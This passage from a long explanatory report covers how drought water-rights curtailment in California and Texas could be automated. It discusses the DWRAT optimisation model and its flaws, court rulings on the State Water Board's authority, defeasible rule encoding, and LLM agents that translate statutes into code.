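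Much of the result came from one gauge. The estimated natural flow at Lake Pillsbury, high in the basin, was zero, so the model assigned no water to any sub-basin whose flow it scaled from that gauge. About three quarters of the curtailed rights were in those sub-basins, including two that the Pacific Gas and Electric Company used to send water to the Russian River for hydropower. Those two rights made up 239 of the 272 acre-feet of demand in the basin and about 97 percent of the model's shortage. However, the company diverted water below a reservoir, and DWRAT does not count water released from storage, so the model's zero does not show that the company's intake was dry.

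The Board's later decisions moved towards the model's pattern. Laird (2018), in *Drought Water Rights Allocation Tool*, reports that by early August the Board had released 22 downstream appropriators after recalibrating two gauges and reassessing supply. In September it released the users on the Van Duzen. These releases suggest that the blanket order had cut off some users who had water. But flows and demand had also changed since June, and the researchers had no measurements of who could have diverted lawfully on the day itself.

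Lord and colleagues also ran the model for 30 June in 102 past years, using reconstructed flows. It curtailed at least one user in 88 of those years, whereas before 2014 the state had declared such shortages only once, in 1977. The model probably curtailed users too often, because it applied recent demand to the whole period and left out stored water and return flow. A right's location again mattered more than its date. In Lord's thesis, the power company's 1905 right is short in 64 percent of the years, while a 2001 right near the river's mouth is never short.

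### More users cut as the river rose

To check that more water led to fewer curtailments, as it should, Lord and colleagues raised the flow at Scotia, the lowest gauge, in small steps and counted the curtailed users each time. The count mostly fell, but it rose slightly at twelve points, at flows of between 50 and 100 acre-feet a day and between 800 and 850. The total volume of the shortage fell throughout. The researchers could not explain the increases, which Lord's thesis says may reflect errors in the model.

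Strict priority alone would not produce this result, because if extra water enters a river and is counted in every downstream total, the program can give someone more water without taking any from anyone else. Two features of DWRAT could produce it, although nobody has shown that either did.

First, the supply estimate can leave more users short when flow is higher. Suppose a senior user upstream wants 10 units and a junior user downstream wants 2. At low flow, the model estimates 4 units upstream and 6 at the outlet, so the senior gets 4 and the junior gets 2. At a higher flow, it estimates 6 upstream but only 7 at the outlet, so the senior gets 6 and the junior gets 1. Both users are now short instead of one, although the total shortage has fallen from 6 units to 5. On a real river that loses no water along the way, flow at the outlet would rise by at least as much as flow upstream, but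 separate statistical estimates for different parts of a river do not guarantee this.

Second, the program gives its most junior user a weight of zero. Whether that user gets water doesn't affect the objective, so the solver could serve that user at one flow and not at the next.

Laird repeated the analysis in 2018, and the count fell steadily as the flow rose. The new version used a different solver and a different equation to relate the gauges, so the comparison does not identify the cause.

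Laird found a clear software fault in the Sacramento River version of the tool. In a test for August 2015, it gave riparian users in 23 sub-basins no water when they should have received some. In many cases, the program had correctly calculated a fraction of 1, meaning a full supply, and then allocated nothing. The missing water was about 5 percent of all riparian demand. Laird rewrote the tool in Python with the same legal logic, and the fault disappeared. The cause seemed to be how the spreadsheet handled the riparian program, but Laird never found the exact line. A one-line test comparing each allocation with the user's fraction times normal use would have exposed the fault.

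### Trading one kind of error for another

Officials have to order cuts before they know how much water will arrive. If less arrives than forecast, some users who were told they could divert will find no water, which Lord and colleagues call a false promise. If more arrives, some users will have stopped diverting unnecessarily, which is called a false curtailment.

Let *C*(*Q*) be the number of users the program curtails at flow *Q*. If the forecast is *F*, the buffer is *B* and the actual flow is *Q*, then

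false promises = *C*(*Q*) − *C*(*F* − *B*), or zero if that is negative

false curtailments = *C*(*F* − *B*) − *C*(*Q*), or zero if that is negative.

For example, if officials curtail eight users and the river's flow turns out to require curtailing ten, they have made two false promises. If it requires only five, they have made three false curtailments. Averaging over the possible flows gives the expected number of each.

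A buffer makes the program act as if the river held less water than the forecast. On the invented river, now with five riparian users and eleven appropriators, the forecast was 60 units and the standard deviation of the actual flow was 30. With no buffer, officials could expect 1.1 false promises and 2.6 false curtailments. A larger buffer reduced false promises and increased false curtailments. With a buffer of 40 units, the program curtailed every user, so no false promises were possible.

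Total errors were lowest with no buffer, but the researchers tested only buffers of zero or more. Even at zero, false curtailments outnumbered false promises, so a negative buffer, which treats the river as slightly fuller than forecast, might have reduced the total further.

The total is a poor guide to what the law requires. A false promise can leave a senior without water because a junior upstream has already taken it, while a false curtailment makes a junior stop needlessly. Ranking rights by date protects the senior but does not specify how many false curtailments are acceptable to prevent one false promise. Somebody with authority has to make that tradeoff by choosing the buffer, but if the program comes with a default value, whoever set the default has already chosen.

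Counting users also hides some errors. A household and an irrigation district count equally. If officials wrongly cut one user and wrongly promise water to another, the two counts match and the formulas give zero errors. Errors cannot cancel out this way if all the flows rise and fall together and each user has a single cut-off point, as on the invented river, but they could when one tributary runs drier than expected and another wetter.

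Lord and colleagues also proposed running the program in advance for many different flows and telling users the gauge reading below which they should stop taking water. On the Eel, the power company's 1905 right had a threshold of 814 acre-feet a day at Scotia, and the 2001 right had a threshold of 24. Users could then plan ahead and check the gauge themselves. Laird warns that a single threshold marks only the flow at which a user would get a full supply, so it cannot express a partial cut. It might also stop some upstream users unnecessarily.

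### What the model leaves out

DWRAT calculated the cuts for June 2014 from demand figures that were between one and four years old. It also spread each month's use evenly across its days, although farmers rarely irrigate by the same amount every day. Past use may also be a poor guide to demand in a drought. Lord and colleagues suggest that large users announce their needs before each round of cuts.

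The supply figures have errors in both directions. They omit return flow and reservoir releases, which makes the river look too small and causes needless cuts. They also omit groundwater, which makes the river look too large, because farmers who lose river water often pump from wells, and that pumping can draw down the stream.

That effect can be large. The State Water Board's *Water Availability Analysis Methodology for Pending Applications on The Mainstem Russian River* (2025) describes simulations of the Santa Rosa Plain with and without agricultural pumping. At six points, pumping reduced average streamflow by 2 to 5 percent in February and by 22 to 64 percent in August. Board staff note that these long-term averages understate the effect in dry years, when officials order curtailments.

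The model also assumes that every user in a sub-basin can reach all of the sub-basin's water, although some of that water enters below their intakes. Lund, Lord and colleagues, reviewing versions of the tool for the Eel, Russian, Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers, report that local environmental requirements were largely unavailable for all four. The program can include a minimum flow for fish, but the researchers left it at zero for the Eel.

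### From a research paper to a regulation

According to Laird, the Board was still not using DWRAT to issue shortage notices in 2018. That changed in the next drought, when an emergency regulation for the Russian River took effect on 12 July 2021, according to *Section 877.2* of the California Code of Regulations. For the lower river, the State Water Board incorporated into the regulation, by reference, a description of DWRAT's equations and the journal article on linear programming for the Eel River.

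The regulation allowed officials to use DWRAT "or comparable tools" and to consider other reliable information, but the deputy director still made the decision. The 2021 rule used a simpler test on the upper river. All diversions without an exemption had to stop when storage in Lake Mendocino fell below set levels and the local water agency was releasing stored water to meet basic needs.

In May 2022, the Board revised the regulation to cover the whole river and replaced the two documents with its own description of the equations, dated January 2022. Under the revised regulation, the deputy director used the results to publish a list of water rights whose holders had to stop or reduce diversions. Each update to the list became a binding order the day after it appeared.

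The Board's version of the tool differs from the one for the Eel. According to the State Water Board's *Supply and Demand Assessment (SDA)*, it uses 28 sub-basins, runs separately for the upper and lower river, and includes imported water. It uses hydrologic models, whereas the Eel version scales up readings from three gauges. Staff had to recalibrate one of these models because federal scientists had fitted it to November–April flows and the Board needed it for spring and summer.

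The 2022 regulation also let officials assign each riparian user a water budget based on reports for 2017 to 2019. A user who disagreed had 14 days to submit planned diversions for each of the next twelve months, along with the purpose and past use. The deputy director could accept, revise or reject the figures, and the original order applied in the meantime. This process resembles the advance notice that Lord and colleagues had recommended.

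Riparian users who had not reported for those years and did not submit a plan dropped to the lowest priority while the regulation lasted. In the program, they move from the first stage to the end of the second. A programmer who knew only the general doctrine would have left them in the first stage, ahead of everyone in the second.

For the much larger Delta watershed, the Board used a separate spreadsheet method, based on demand reports from 2018 and 2019, to support curtailments from August 2021 to April 2023. Staff revised the method repeatedly in response to comments and new data, and in March 2023 they were still discussing how to add return flow. The regulation behind it expired that August, because such emergency rules last up to a year unless the Board renews them. In April 2024, the Board released a trial Python version of the method, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

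### New tools and a new database

The Board has since made this work permanent. Dutton, Sohrabi and colleagues (2024), in *Water Supply and Demand Assessment Program*, describe a unit with nine positions and a $15 million modelling contract. The unit began with three pilot watersheds and planned supply and demand models for six more.

In March 2025, Board staff described a new tool, based on DWRAT's structure, that estimates whether the Russian River has water left for new permits. It fixes one of the original model's faults by splitting 17 of the 28 sub-basins into headwaters and main river, so users on side streams are no longer modeled as able to draw on water in the main channel. It still leaves out return flow, stored releases and imported water, because staff could not model them accurately.

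The permit tool assumes that senior users take everything their rights allow, whereas the curtailment tool starts from what they have reported using. A new permit may last for decades, so it should leave room for senior users to exercise their full rights. The curtailment tool is for droughts, when reserving water that senior users will not take would cut off junior users unnecessarily. Although the two tools' equations are almost the same, a developer who moved the demand data from one to the other would get the wrong answer.

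The Board also replaced its water-rights database with CalWATRS in 2025. *Cal WATRS* (Maven's Notebook, 2025) reports that the Board took two years to build it, to get faster, more accurate data for its decisions. Right holders can now see all their records and file their reports in one place, which should help with missing and mismatched records.

The reports still arrive late. The State Water Board's *Annual Water Diversion and Use Reporting Help* gives 31 January 2027 as the deadline for reporting water used between October 2025 and September 2026. A farmer may therefore not report water pumped in July until six months later, after the dry season has ended. An agent that allocates water in summer would have to rely on reports from earlier years, or on separate reports that officials demand during a drought.

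A 2025 state law extended the Scott River's emergency regulation until 2031 unless permanent flow rules replace it sooner. The regulation uses gauge thresholds, so supply doesn't have to be estimated in every sub-basin, but the accuracy of one gauge matters more. The State Water Board's *Scott River Watershed* notice reports that staff adjusted the Fort Jones readings upward after a field measurement on 14 May 2026. Before that correction, an agent that read the gauge automatically would have underestimated the river's flow and might have ordered cuts too early.

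## How can exceptions, conflicting rules and limits of authority be represented?

The optimisation programs described so far apply a given order of priority to every user, but real priority rules have exceptions. In *El Dorado Irrigation Dist. v. St. Water Resources* (2006), a California appeal court wrote that the rule of priority "is not absolute". The State Water Board must protect the order of rights unless, for example, doing so would cause an unreasonable use of water or harm public interests in the river. Logicians call this a defeasible rule, one that holds unless a stated exception or a stronger rule applies.

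A program that stores only ranks cannot represent exceptions, the date on which an order expires, or the limits of the agency's power. The outcomes of cases from California and Texas depended on these details.

### A ranking the Board had no power to enforce

On 12 June 2015, in the fourth year of a drought, the State Water Board sent notices to appropriators in the Sacramento and San Joaquin watersheds whose rights dated from between 1903 and 1914, when the permit system began. The Board told them to stop diverting at once and warned of penalties of $1,000 a day plus $2,500 for each acre-foot. Several irrigation districts and water agencies sued, and they won in the California Court of Appeal in *California Water Curtailment Cases* (2022).

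The Board relied on section 1052(a) of the Water Code, which makes it a trespass to divert water "subject to this division other than as authorized in this division". The division is the part of the code that contains the permit system. The Board argued that a water right includes its place in the order of priority, so anyone who takes water out of turn takes more than the right allows, which is an unauthorised diversion.

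The court rejected this reasoning, which a programmer might well have followed. It accepted that the Board can investigate whether a pre-1914 right is valid, how large it is and whether its holder has exceeded it. But it found nothing in the division that let the Board enforce priorities among valid pre-1914 rights merely because supply was short. People had acquired those rights before the 1913 act that created the permit system, and that act left existing lawful appropriations unchanged.

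The judges did not ask whether the Board had estimated the shortage correctly, because the notices would have been unlawful even if it had.

A different provision, section 1058.5, lets the Board adopt emergency regulations that require curtailment when no water is available at a user's priority. The court wrote that if the Board had done so in 2015, its orders "might well have been within its authority". The Board adopted such a regulation for the Delta in the next drought. An agent could compute the same list of cuts under either provision, so it has to record the legal power to make cuts separately from the order of priority.

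The system also has to record the reason for each order when an official issues it. The Board argued on appeal that some of the water in the Delta had come from reservoirs, and that the old rights did not cover stored water. The court would not uphold the notices on that ground because the Board had cited only the general shortage in them. The trial court had also found that the Board should have given users a chance to be heard before curtailing them, and the Board did not appeal that finding. The authority to curtail can therefore depend on a step, such as a hearing, that a calculation cannot replace.

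### Senior rights and reasonable use

The Stanford Vina Ranch Irrigation Company manages riparian and pre-1914 rights on Deer Creek, a tributary of the Sacramento. A court decree from the 1920s entitles it to about 66 percent of the creek's flow. In May 2014 the State Water Board adopted emergency regulations to protect migrating salmon and steelhead trout. The regulations declared any diversion unreasonable if it would reduce the creek's flow below a set minimum. On 5 June, with 17.7 cubic feet per second passing the company's dam, the Board ordered everyone on the creek to stop or reduce diversions until the flow met the minimum.

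The company argued that the Board had taken its property without compensation and should have held an evidentiary hearing before adopting the regulations. The California Court of Appeal ruled against it in *Stanford Vina Ranch Irrigation Co. v. State of Cal* (2020). Since 1928 the state constitution has limited every water right to reasonable use. The regulations validly defined unreasonable use on Deer Creek during the drought, so the company had never owned a right to that water and the Board had taken nothing from it. Legal Planet's *California Appellate Court Upholds Water Board's Broad Drought Response Authority* notes that a use that is reasonable in a normal year can therefore become unreasonable in a drought.

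The users in both lawsuits held some of the oldest rights in the state. The Board lost over the 2015 notices, where it relied on section 1052(a), and won over Deer Creek, where it relied on the constitution and an emergency regulation. A single field for pre-1914 rights would therefore be wrong for Deer Creek if set to "do not curtail" and wrong for the 2015 notices if set to "curtail by date".

A programmer could encode the Deer Creek rule either as an exception that overrides seniority or as a cap on the right itself. Both give the same allocation, but an exception implies that the state took water someone owned and may have to pay for it, as a Texas city must for an emergency transfer. The court's reasoning supports the cap, which creates no such claim.

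The regulation also shows that a single minimum-flow rule can contain several conditions and exceptions. From April to June, if adult spring-run salmon were present, the minimum was 50 cubic feet per second. The Board could raise it to 100 for one to three days when observers saw fish below the dam. If only young fish were present, the minimum was 20. If the creek's full natural flow was less than any of these minimums, the full natural flow was enough, which avoids the impossible limits that Israel and Lund warned about.

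If a wildlife agency's survey found that the fish migration was over, the deputy director had to suspend the order by the next business day. The Board suspended the June order on the 24th. An agent would need the survey result as an input. Seniority still mattered within these limits, because the Board had to curtail diversions in order of priority if the creek could support only some of them.

### The health and safety exception

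The Scott River's allowance of 55 gallons per person per day comes from the California Code of Regulations' *Minimum Human Health and Safety Needs*. The exception covers only water that people need to prevent harm to health or safety and cannot feasibly get elsewhere. It includes water for basic household uses, a noncommercial vegetable garden and domestic animals. Commercial irrigation and commercial livestock do not qualify, although the State Water Board lists a separate exception for watering livestock.

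Users who self-certify do not have to wait for approval, but the certification has to confirm that:

- the total under all the user's rights is no more than 55 gallons per person per day
- the user draws on every other available source first
- the user and everyone supplied follow the strictest existing conservation plan for the area
- an urban supplier has declared a water shortage emergency and has adopted, or will adopt, limits on deliveries
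- the user has tried to find other water, or has a plan to do so.

The 55-gallon allowance applies to each person, so a program that gave each water right its own allowance could count the same household twice. Suppose a village of 200 people has a well that yields 6,000 gallons a day. Its daily allowance is 11,000 gallons, so after using the well it can take the other 5,000 from the river. That is about 0.015 acre-feet, which would rarely make a visible difference to a senior irrigator.

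Anyone petitioning for more than 55 gallons must estimate the quantity, explain the circumstances, describe conservation measures and state when use will fall to 55 gallons, or why it will not. The same procedure covers needs that can't be expressed per person, such as water for a power station that the grid depends on. The deputy director decides, and until then the diversion may continue only as far as necessary to resolve an immediate threat. A program with a single yes-or-no field for "exempt" could not represent that interim status.

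The exception takes priority over both senior rights and water for fish. The user must still hold a valid right of some kind, because the exception lifts a curtailment but does not create a right. The exception also has a written source and a quantity. TCEQ's exemption for Texas cities failed in *TCEQ v. Texas Farm Bureau* because the agency had no power to create it.

### An emergency order with an expiry date

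A 2001 agreement requires Corpus Christi to release water to the Nueces estuary, in amounts that depend on how full the city's two reservoirs on the river system are. The city could withhold all of this water when the reservoirs were less than 30 percent full. On 25 August 2026, TCEQ's executive director signed an emergency order that raised this threshold to 50 percent. *TCEQ to decide Wednesday whether to uphold emergency order* (KRIS 6 News, 2026) gives the release targets.

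| Combined storage | Annual target, 2001 agreement (acre-feet) | Annual target, emergency order (acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent or more | 138,000 | 138,000 |
| 50 to 70 percent | 97,000 | 97,000 |
| 40 to 50 percent | 97,000 | 0 |
| 30 to 40 percent | 14,400 | 0 |
| Below 30 percent | 0 | 0 |

*Water Supply Update No. 71* (Winkelmann, 2026) reports that the reservoirs stood at 42.4 percent three days later. TCEQ estimated that, without the order, the city would have had to release about 36,500 acre-feet over the next 120 days if storage stayed above 40 percent. The order reduced the required release to zero. An agent that had loaded the 2001 agreement in July and never checked for changes would have released water the city could lawfully keep.

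A statute allows an agency order to displace a long-standing requirement like this. Under Texas Water Code § 5.506, the commission may suspend a permit condition that protects bays and estuaries if it finds an emergency that it cannot practicably resolve in another way. Section 5.501 allows emergency orders without prior notice or a hearing. The director issued this one without a hearing, and the three commissioners affirmed it on 9 September.

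The order runs until 23 December 2026, but public accounts differ on what happens next. The City of Corpus Christi's *TCEQ Approves Request to Pause Reservoir Pass-Through Requirements* (2026) says the order extends automatically for 60 days if storage is still below 50 percent, and KRIS 6 News reports the same. The City of Corpus Christi's *TCEQ Commissioners Affirm Emergency Order Suspending Pass-Through Releases into Bays and Estuaries* (2026) says TCEQ will review whether an extension is warranted. If storage is 45 percent on 24 December and TCEQ has not acted, the estuary's target is zero under the first account and could be 97,000 acre-feet a year under the second. A developer would have to settle this from the order itself, because a press release is not a safe source for an end date.

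The conditions attached to an exception matter as much as its dates. On the day the director signed the order, Corpus Christi lifted a rule that had limited automatic lawn sprinklers to once a week, according to Inside Climate News' *Corpus Christi Withholds Water to Wetlands While Lifting Restrictions on Lawns*. A Californian who relied on the health and safety exception would have had to certify strict conservation, but the Texas order did not prevent the city from relaxing its limits. TCEQ found no fish kills that it could attribute directly to the lack of releases, while the director of a local estuary programme told the city council that Nueces Bay had become saltier than the Gulf of Mexico. An agent carrying out the order would have to withhold the water whether or not the city conserved, because it could not add a conservation condition of its own.

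### Logics that allow for exceptions

New facts can overturn a legal conclusion, so a program that applies legal rules must be able to withdraw one. Ordinary mathematical logic does not allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows after more are added. The State Water Board's *Scott River Watershed Curtailment Orders and Addendums for 2025 Scott-Shasta Emergency Regulations* (2025) records an example. In July 2025 the Board reinstated curtailments on the Scott River because the Fort Jones gauge had fallen below the month's minimum of 50 cubic feet per second. Residents doubted the reading, federal scientists revised it upward, and the Board suspended the curtailments on 22 July.

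Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, provides a notation for this. He wrote a default as

*A* : *B* / *C*

which means that if *A* is established and nothing known rules out *B*, one may conclude *C*. For Deer Creek, *A* could be "the company holds a valid right", *B* "the diversion is reasonable" and *C* "the company may divert in its turn". Once the Board adopts a regulation that makes the diversion unreasonable, the conclusion no longer follows, and nobody has to rewrite the rule.

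Two defaults can conflict, as when one gives water to the farm with the oldest right and another gives the same water to homes that have no water. Reiter's logic then yields two separate sets of conclusions, each consistent, and does not choose between them. Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute and others developed, adds a list of which rules override which others. A rule's conclusion stands only if every applicable rule for the opposite conclusion loses to a stronger one. If neither side is stronger, the cautious versions of the logic draw no conclusion, and an agent can then refer the case to an official.

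Someone still has to write the list that ranks the rules. Lawyers usually prefer higher law to lower law, specific rules to general ones, and later rules to earlier ones. These preferences can conflict, as when an old constitutional clause contradicts a new regulation. Following them can also give the wrong answer. The Corpus Christi order, issued by an agency official, displaced a 25-year-old agreement because a statute gave the agency that power.

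Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) at Imperial College London gave an early demonstration of law as a program. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, they translated a large part of the 1981 Act into if-then rules that a computer could apply to a person's circumstances. Under one rule, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if either parent was a citizen or settled there.

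The Act's provision for abandoned babies was harder to encode, because it presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the country meets the conditions for citizenship "unless the contrary is shown". The programmers could express this by negation as failure, under which a program treats a statement as false if it cannot prove the statement true. A baby therefore counts as a citizen until somebody supplies evidence about the parents.

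Negation as failure suits that provision because the Act puts the burden of proof on whoever challenges the baby's citizenship. It can be dangerous elsewhere. In the Texas blackouts, utilities had no record that certain gas sites were critical, so they cut their power as if they were not. California's exception puts the burden on the user, who has to certify that there is no other water, so an empty database field cannot establish it. For every condition, a programmer needs to decide how to treat a missing fact and identify the clause that supports that choice.

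### Keeping code next to the law

Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law*, describe a language whose basic structure is a general rule with exceptions. The programmer copies the statute into the file and writes the code for each provision beneath its text. A lawyer can then compare the code with the statute paragraph by paragraph, and when a legislature amends a clause, the programmer can find the code that depends on it.

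To compute a value, a Catala program checks the exceptions before the general rule. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses it, and if none applies, it uses the general rule. If two apply at once and the programmer has not ranked them, the program stops and reports a conflict. A conventional program made of nested "if" statements would use whichever exception the programmer put first, and people might not notice that the law doesn't settle which one applies.

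The Catala team applied the language to US tax law and French family benefits, and found a bug in the official software for those benefits. They also used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that the central steps of their compiler preserve the meaning of the code. The proof does not cover the translation of the statute into Catala, which still depends on people reading the law correctly.

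Some rules also have no paragraph of their own. Someone who translated section 1052(a) into code in 2015 could have matched every phrase and still adopted the Board's reading, because the limit on that reading comes from the 2022 opinion. The record of sources for a clause of code therefore has to include the court decisions that interpret the underlying statute.

### A small rule set

An invented creek in California has a natural flow of 40 units. An irrigation district with a right from 1880 wants 30 units, and a farm with a right from 1910 also wants 30. A group of households with a right from 1990 wants 40 and has certified that it needs 4 for health and safety. A one-year emergency regulation protects 20 units for fish.

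```
RULE basic_needs
  effect:     certified users keep their minimum supply
  source:     emergency regulation, section 3
  rank:       1
  exception:  none
  authority:  deputy director, on certification
  start:      1 July 2026
  end:        30 June 2027

RULE fish_flow
  effect:     leave 20 units in the creek,
              or the full natural flow if that is less
  source:     emergency regulation, section 2
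  rank:       2
  exception:  basic_needs
  authority:  deputy director, over all rights
  start:      1 July 2026
  end:        30 June 2027

RULE date_order
  effect:     serve older rights before newer ones
  source:     law of prior appropriation
  rank:       3
  exception:  basic_needs, fish_flow
  authority:  (a) Board, over post-1914 rights,
                  under section 1052(a); no end date
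              (b) deputy director, over all rights,
                  under emergency regulation, section 1;
                  ends 30 June 2027
  start:      before 1914
  end:        none
```

Each rule here has a rank that determines which rule prevails in a conflict. A user's place in the queue depends on the date of their right. The priority rule has no end date, but one of the powers to enforce it does, so each power needs its own dates.

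The program processes the rules as follows.

```
ON the date of the decision:
  drop every rule and power that is not in force
  if two rules conflict, apply the one ranked nearer to 1
  if their ranks are equal, stop and refer the conflict
  send the limits and the order of users to the optimiser
  FOR each cut in the result:
    find a power that covers that right on that date
    if there is none, do not issue an order
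```

On 15 August 2026 all three rules are in force. Let *d*, *f* and *h* be the amounts for the district, the farm and the homes. The program gives the optimiser these instructions, each with a label for the rule behind it:

| Instruction | Rule |
|---|---|
| *h* ≥ 4 | basic_needs |
| *d* + *f* + *h* ≤ 40 − 20 | fish_flow |
| Minimise the shortage of *d*, then *f*, then *h* | date_order |

It also adds the usual limits on each user. Using the sequential method or suitable weights, the optimiser then gives the homes their 4 units, the district the remaining 16 and the farm nothing. The emergency regulation covers all three rights, so the deputy director can order every cut.

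The district has the oldest right but is 14 units short, while the newest user receives 4. A test of dates alone would report a priority inversion. The labels let an official trace the 4 units to section 3 of the regulation and confirm that the homes sent in their certification.

If the natural flow dropped to 22 units, the creek could not supply both the 4 units for homes and the 20 for fish. Because basic_needs is an exception to fish_flow, the program would lower the fish limit to 18. If it passed both limits to the optimiser unchanged, no plan could satisfy them. The program has to apply the exception before the optimisation begins or encode it as a separate objective that ranks above the fish flow.

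### The same creek after the regulation expires

On 15 August 2027 the flow is again 40 units, but nobody has renewed the regulation. The protection for fish, the exception for basic needs and the deputy director's power over old rights all ended on the same day. The optimiser now gives the district 30 units, the farm 10 and the homes nothing.

The Board can still order the homes to stop, because their right dates from after 1914. The farm should give up 20 units to the older district, but the farm's right dates from 1910. Under the Curtailment Cases, section 1052(a) does not let the Board cut the farm's supply because of shortage alone. The program finds no power that covers the cut, so it issues no order.

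The agent also shouldn't tell the district to expect 30 units, because only 10 will reach it if the farm is upstream and keeps taking 30. The agent therefore has to solve the problem again with the farm's use fixed at 30, and report both what the district is entitled to and what it is likely to receive. The district could ask a court to enforce its priority, or the Board could consider a new emergency regulation. An official should also be told that the homes have lost their drinking water allowance before anyone sends them an order, since the expiry may have been an oversight.

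A rule's end date can depend on an event. The California Legislature's *AB 263* (2025) extended the Scott River's emergency rules until 1 January 2031 or until the Board adopts permanent ones, whichever comes first, so the end field has to hold both conditions. The Legislature also had to correct the bill so that it preserved the most recent version of the rules, adopted on 27 January 2025. A rule set needs to identify the version of each source as well as its title, or an agent may apply a superseded text for years.

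### Language models as translators

Writing such rules by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it. In *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software*, Gogani-Khiabani, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) used a system of language-model agents to translate parts of the US federal tax code into software. Their main difficulty was checking the software, because nobody has a record of the correct result for every taxpayer, and producing one would require the same legal interpretation as writing the code.

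A multi-agent system for tax software used metamorphic testing, which compares a program's outputs for related cases and does not need the correct answer to any of them. One agent searched for pairs of similar taxpayers whose results differed in a way the law could not justify, and the other agents used these counterexamples to repair the code. On the complex tasks, the system had a worst-case pass rate of 45 percent with a small model, GPT-4o-mini. The larger models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored between 9 and 15 percent without the system.

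Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages are of little use for judging what a model could do at the end of 2026. The comparison is more useful, since a weaker model with systematic tests outperformed stronger ones without them. The method also applies to water allocation. If a tester makes one user's right older and changes nothing else, that user's allocation should not fall. If the tester moves the date past the end of an emergency regulation, all the rules from that regulation should stop applying at once.

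Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Text to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, aimed for a form closer to the rule set above, using deontic logic, which deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. They had language models split the sentences of Australia's telecommunications consumer protection code into small pieces and extract a rule from each, then compared the results with rules written by experts. With good prompts, the models produced rules that were promisingly close to the experts' versions.

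Agreement with experts is a weaker standard than agreement with the law. The State Water Board's lawyers and the court interpreted section 1052(a) differently, so a model trained or graded on the Board's interpretation in 2015 would have scored well despite being wrong about the law. Tests that compare a model's answers across related cases have the same weakness, because a model that consistently applies the same wrong interpretation can pass all of them.

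A person or machine translating the drought rules into code could mishandle many of their phrases without causing an obvious failure. "Under all bases of right" turns a limit on each right into a limit on each person. "Whichever is less" keeps a minimum flow requirement from becoming impossible to meet. Corpus Christi's August statement lets the city hold water back at or below 50 percent storage but extends the order only below 50 percent, so at exactly 50 percent the first provision applies and the second does not. A reviewer can write a test for each such phrase before looking at the generated code, taking the expected result from the legal text and having a lawyer approve it. For the 200-person village, the expected river allowance would be 5,000 gallons, and code that returned 11,000 would fail the test.

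## What should the agent do when a case is unclear?

A case can be unclear because a statute has more than one plausible meaning, a user fits more than one class, or the facts are uncertain. An agent has to tell these apart because different people resolve them. Courts and agency lawyers interpret statutes, the official who keeps the register decides a user's class, and an engineer can correct a meter reading.

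The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in 1958 why careful drafting cannot remove every doubt about what a rule's words mean and which cases they cover. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but reasonable people can disagree about a bicycle or roller skates. Hart argued that a legal term has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where somebody has to choose because the word alone does not settle the answer.

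Lon Fuller, an American legal scholar, replied that even a clear word can mislead. If veterans mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial, the truck is certainly a vehicle, but a rule meant to keep the park quiet and safe hardly requires its removal. A program that asks for help only when it cannot match a word to a record would catch some of Hart's cases but miss Fuller's.

### A 25 percent cut for everyone

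All three kinds of doubt arose in Corpus Christi in 2026. The Texas Tribune reported that by late April the city's two main reservoirs had dropped to 8 percent of capacity, and roughly 20 refineries and other large plants were using up to 60 percent of its water. The city prepared rules for a Level 1 Water Emergency, which it would declare once it expected supply to fall short of demand within 180 days. Every class of customer would then have to cut its use to 25 percent below its baseline.

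The Corpus Christi council gave the rules final approval on 2 June. City of Corpus Christi's *City Council Gives Final Approval of Level 1 Water Emergency Policies* (2026) sets the same baseline of 8,000 gallons a month for every home and allows each to use 6,000. Businesses, large plants and wholesale customers (such as neighbouring towns that resell the water) each have a baseline based on their own past use.

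Corpus Christi officials described the plan in two ways that seem to conflict. Nick Winkelmann, chief operating officer of the city's water department, said state law required equal cuts, according to KRIS 6 News' *Corpus Christi water curtailment must apply equally to all customers*. But when the council first approved the rules in May, the City of Corpus Christi's *City Council Approves Updates to Level 1 Water Emergency Policies* called them "a residential-first approach".

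The two descriptions are consistent given the baselines. The city's 91,000 residential customers were using about 14 million gallons a day, or roughly 4,600 gallons a month each. A limit of 6,000 gallons a month each would allow them 18 million gallons a day, so residential customers as a group would not have to cut back, although households above the limit would have to use less or pay a surcharge. A plant that had kept up its past use would have to cut it by a quarter.

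City staff expected this result even under an earlier draft that allowed homes only 5,250 gallons. They expected homes to contribute "0.0" of the 15.7 million gallons a day they wanted to save, according to *Corpus Christi plans to declare a 'water emergency.' What does that mean?* (Baddour, Satija and Salazar, 2026). The council raised the home baseline, then 7,000 gallons, even though Winkelmann had told KRIS 6 News that it made no sense to "artificially raise" it.

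### Does "all customers" include households?

Winkelmann relied on section 11.039 of the Texas Water Code, which requires a supplier to divide scarce water pro rata among all its customers. Corpus Christi applies that to everyone with a water account. Big Spring, a West Texas city under the same statute, applies pro rata cuts only to its wholesale customers. If a severe shortage threatens public health, the city ranks its retail users, with hospitals first, homes second and schools third, and may stop industrial and commercial use.

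The words "all customers" favour Corpus Christi's reading, but the rest of the section fits wholesale customers better. One formula, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Distribution of Water During Shortage*, subtracts the water a customer would have saved if it had "operated its water system" in line with a conservation plan. A town operates a water system, and a refinery arguably does, but a household doesn't. The section also divides water according to the amount each customer "may be entitled to". A town's contract can state that amount, but the city had to invent a baseline for households.

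State regulators also connect the section with wholesale supply. TCEQ's *Drought Contingency Plans* lists pro rata cuts under section 11.039 among the extra requirements for wholesale suppliers' plans, beyond those for retail suppliers. However, Justia's *Drought Contingency Plans for Irrigation Use* shows that irrigation suppliers must follow the section too, so it is not confined to wholesale. These rules also set out what a drought plan must contain, so they do not settle what the statute means. Big Spring's reading seems stronger for households, but a careful lawyer could defend either.

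Pro rata cuts are lawful whether or not section 11.039 covers households, because a city must make them if it does and may choose to if it doesn't. Big Spring's ranking is lawful only if the section does not cover households. The legal risk of Corpus Christi's generous home baseline falls between the two, because a refinery could argue that a baseline well above most homes' actual use gives households the preference that the section forbids.

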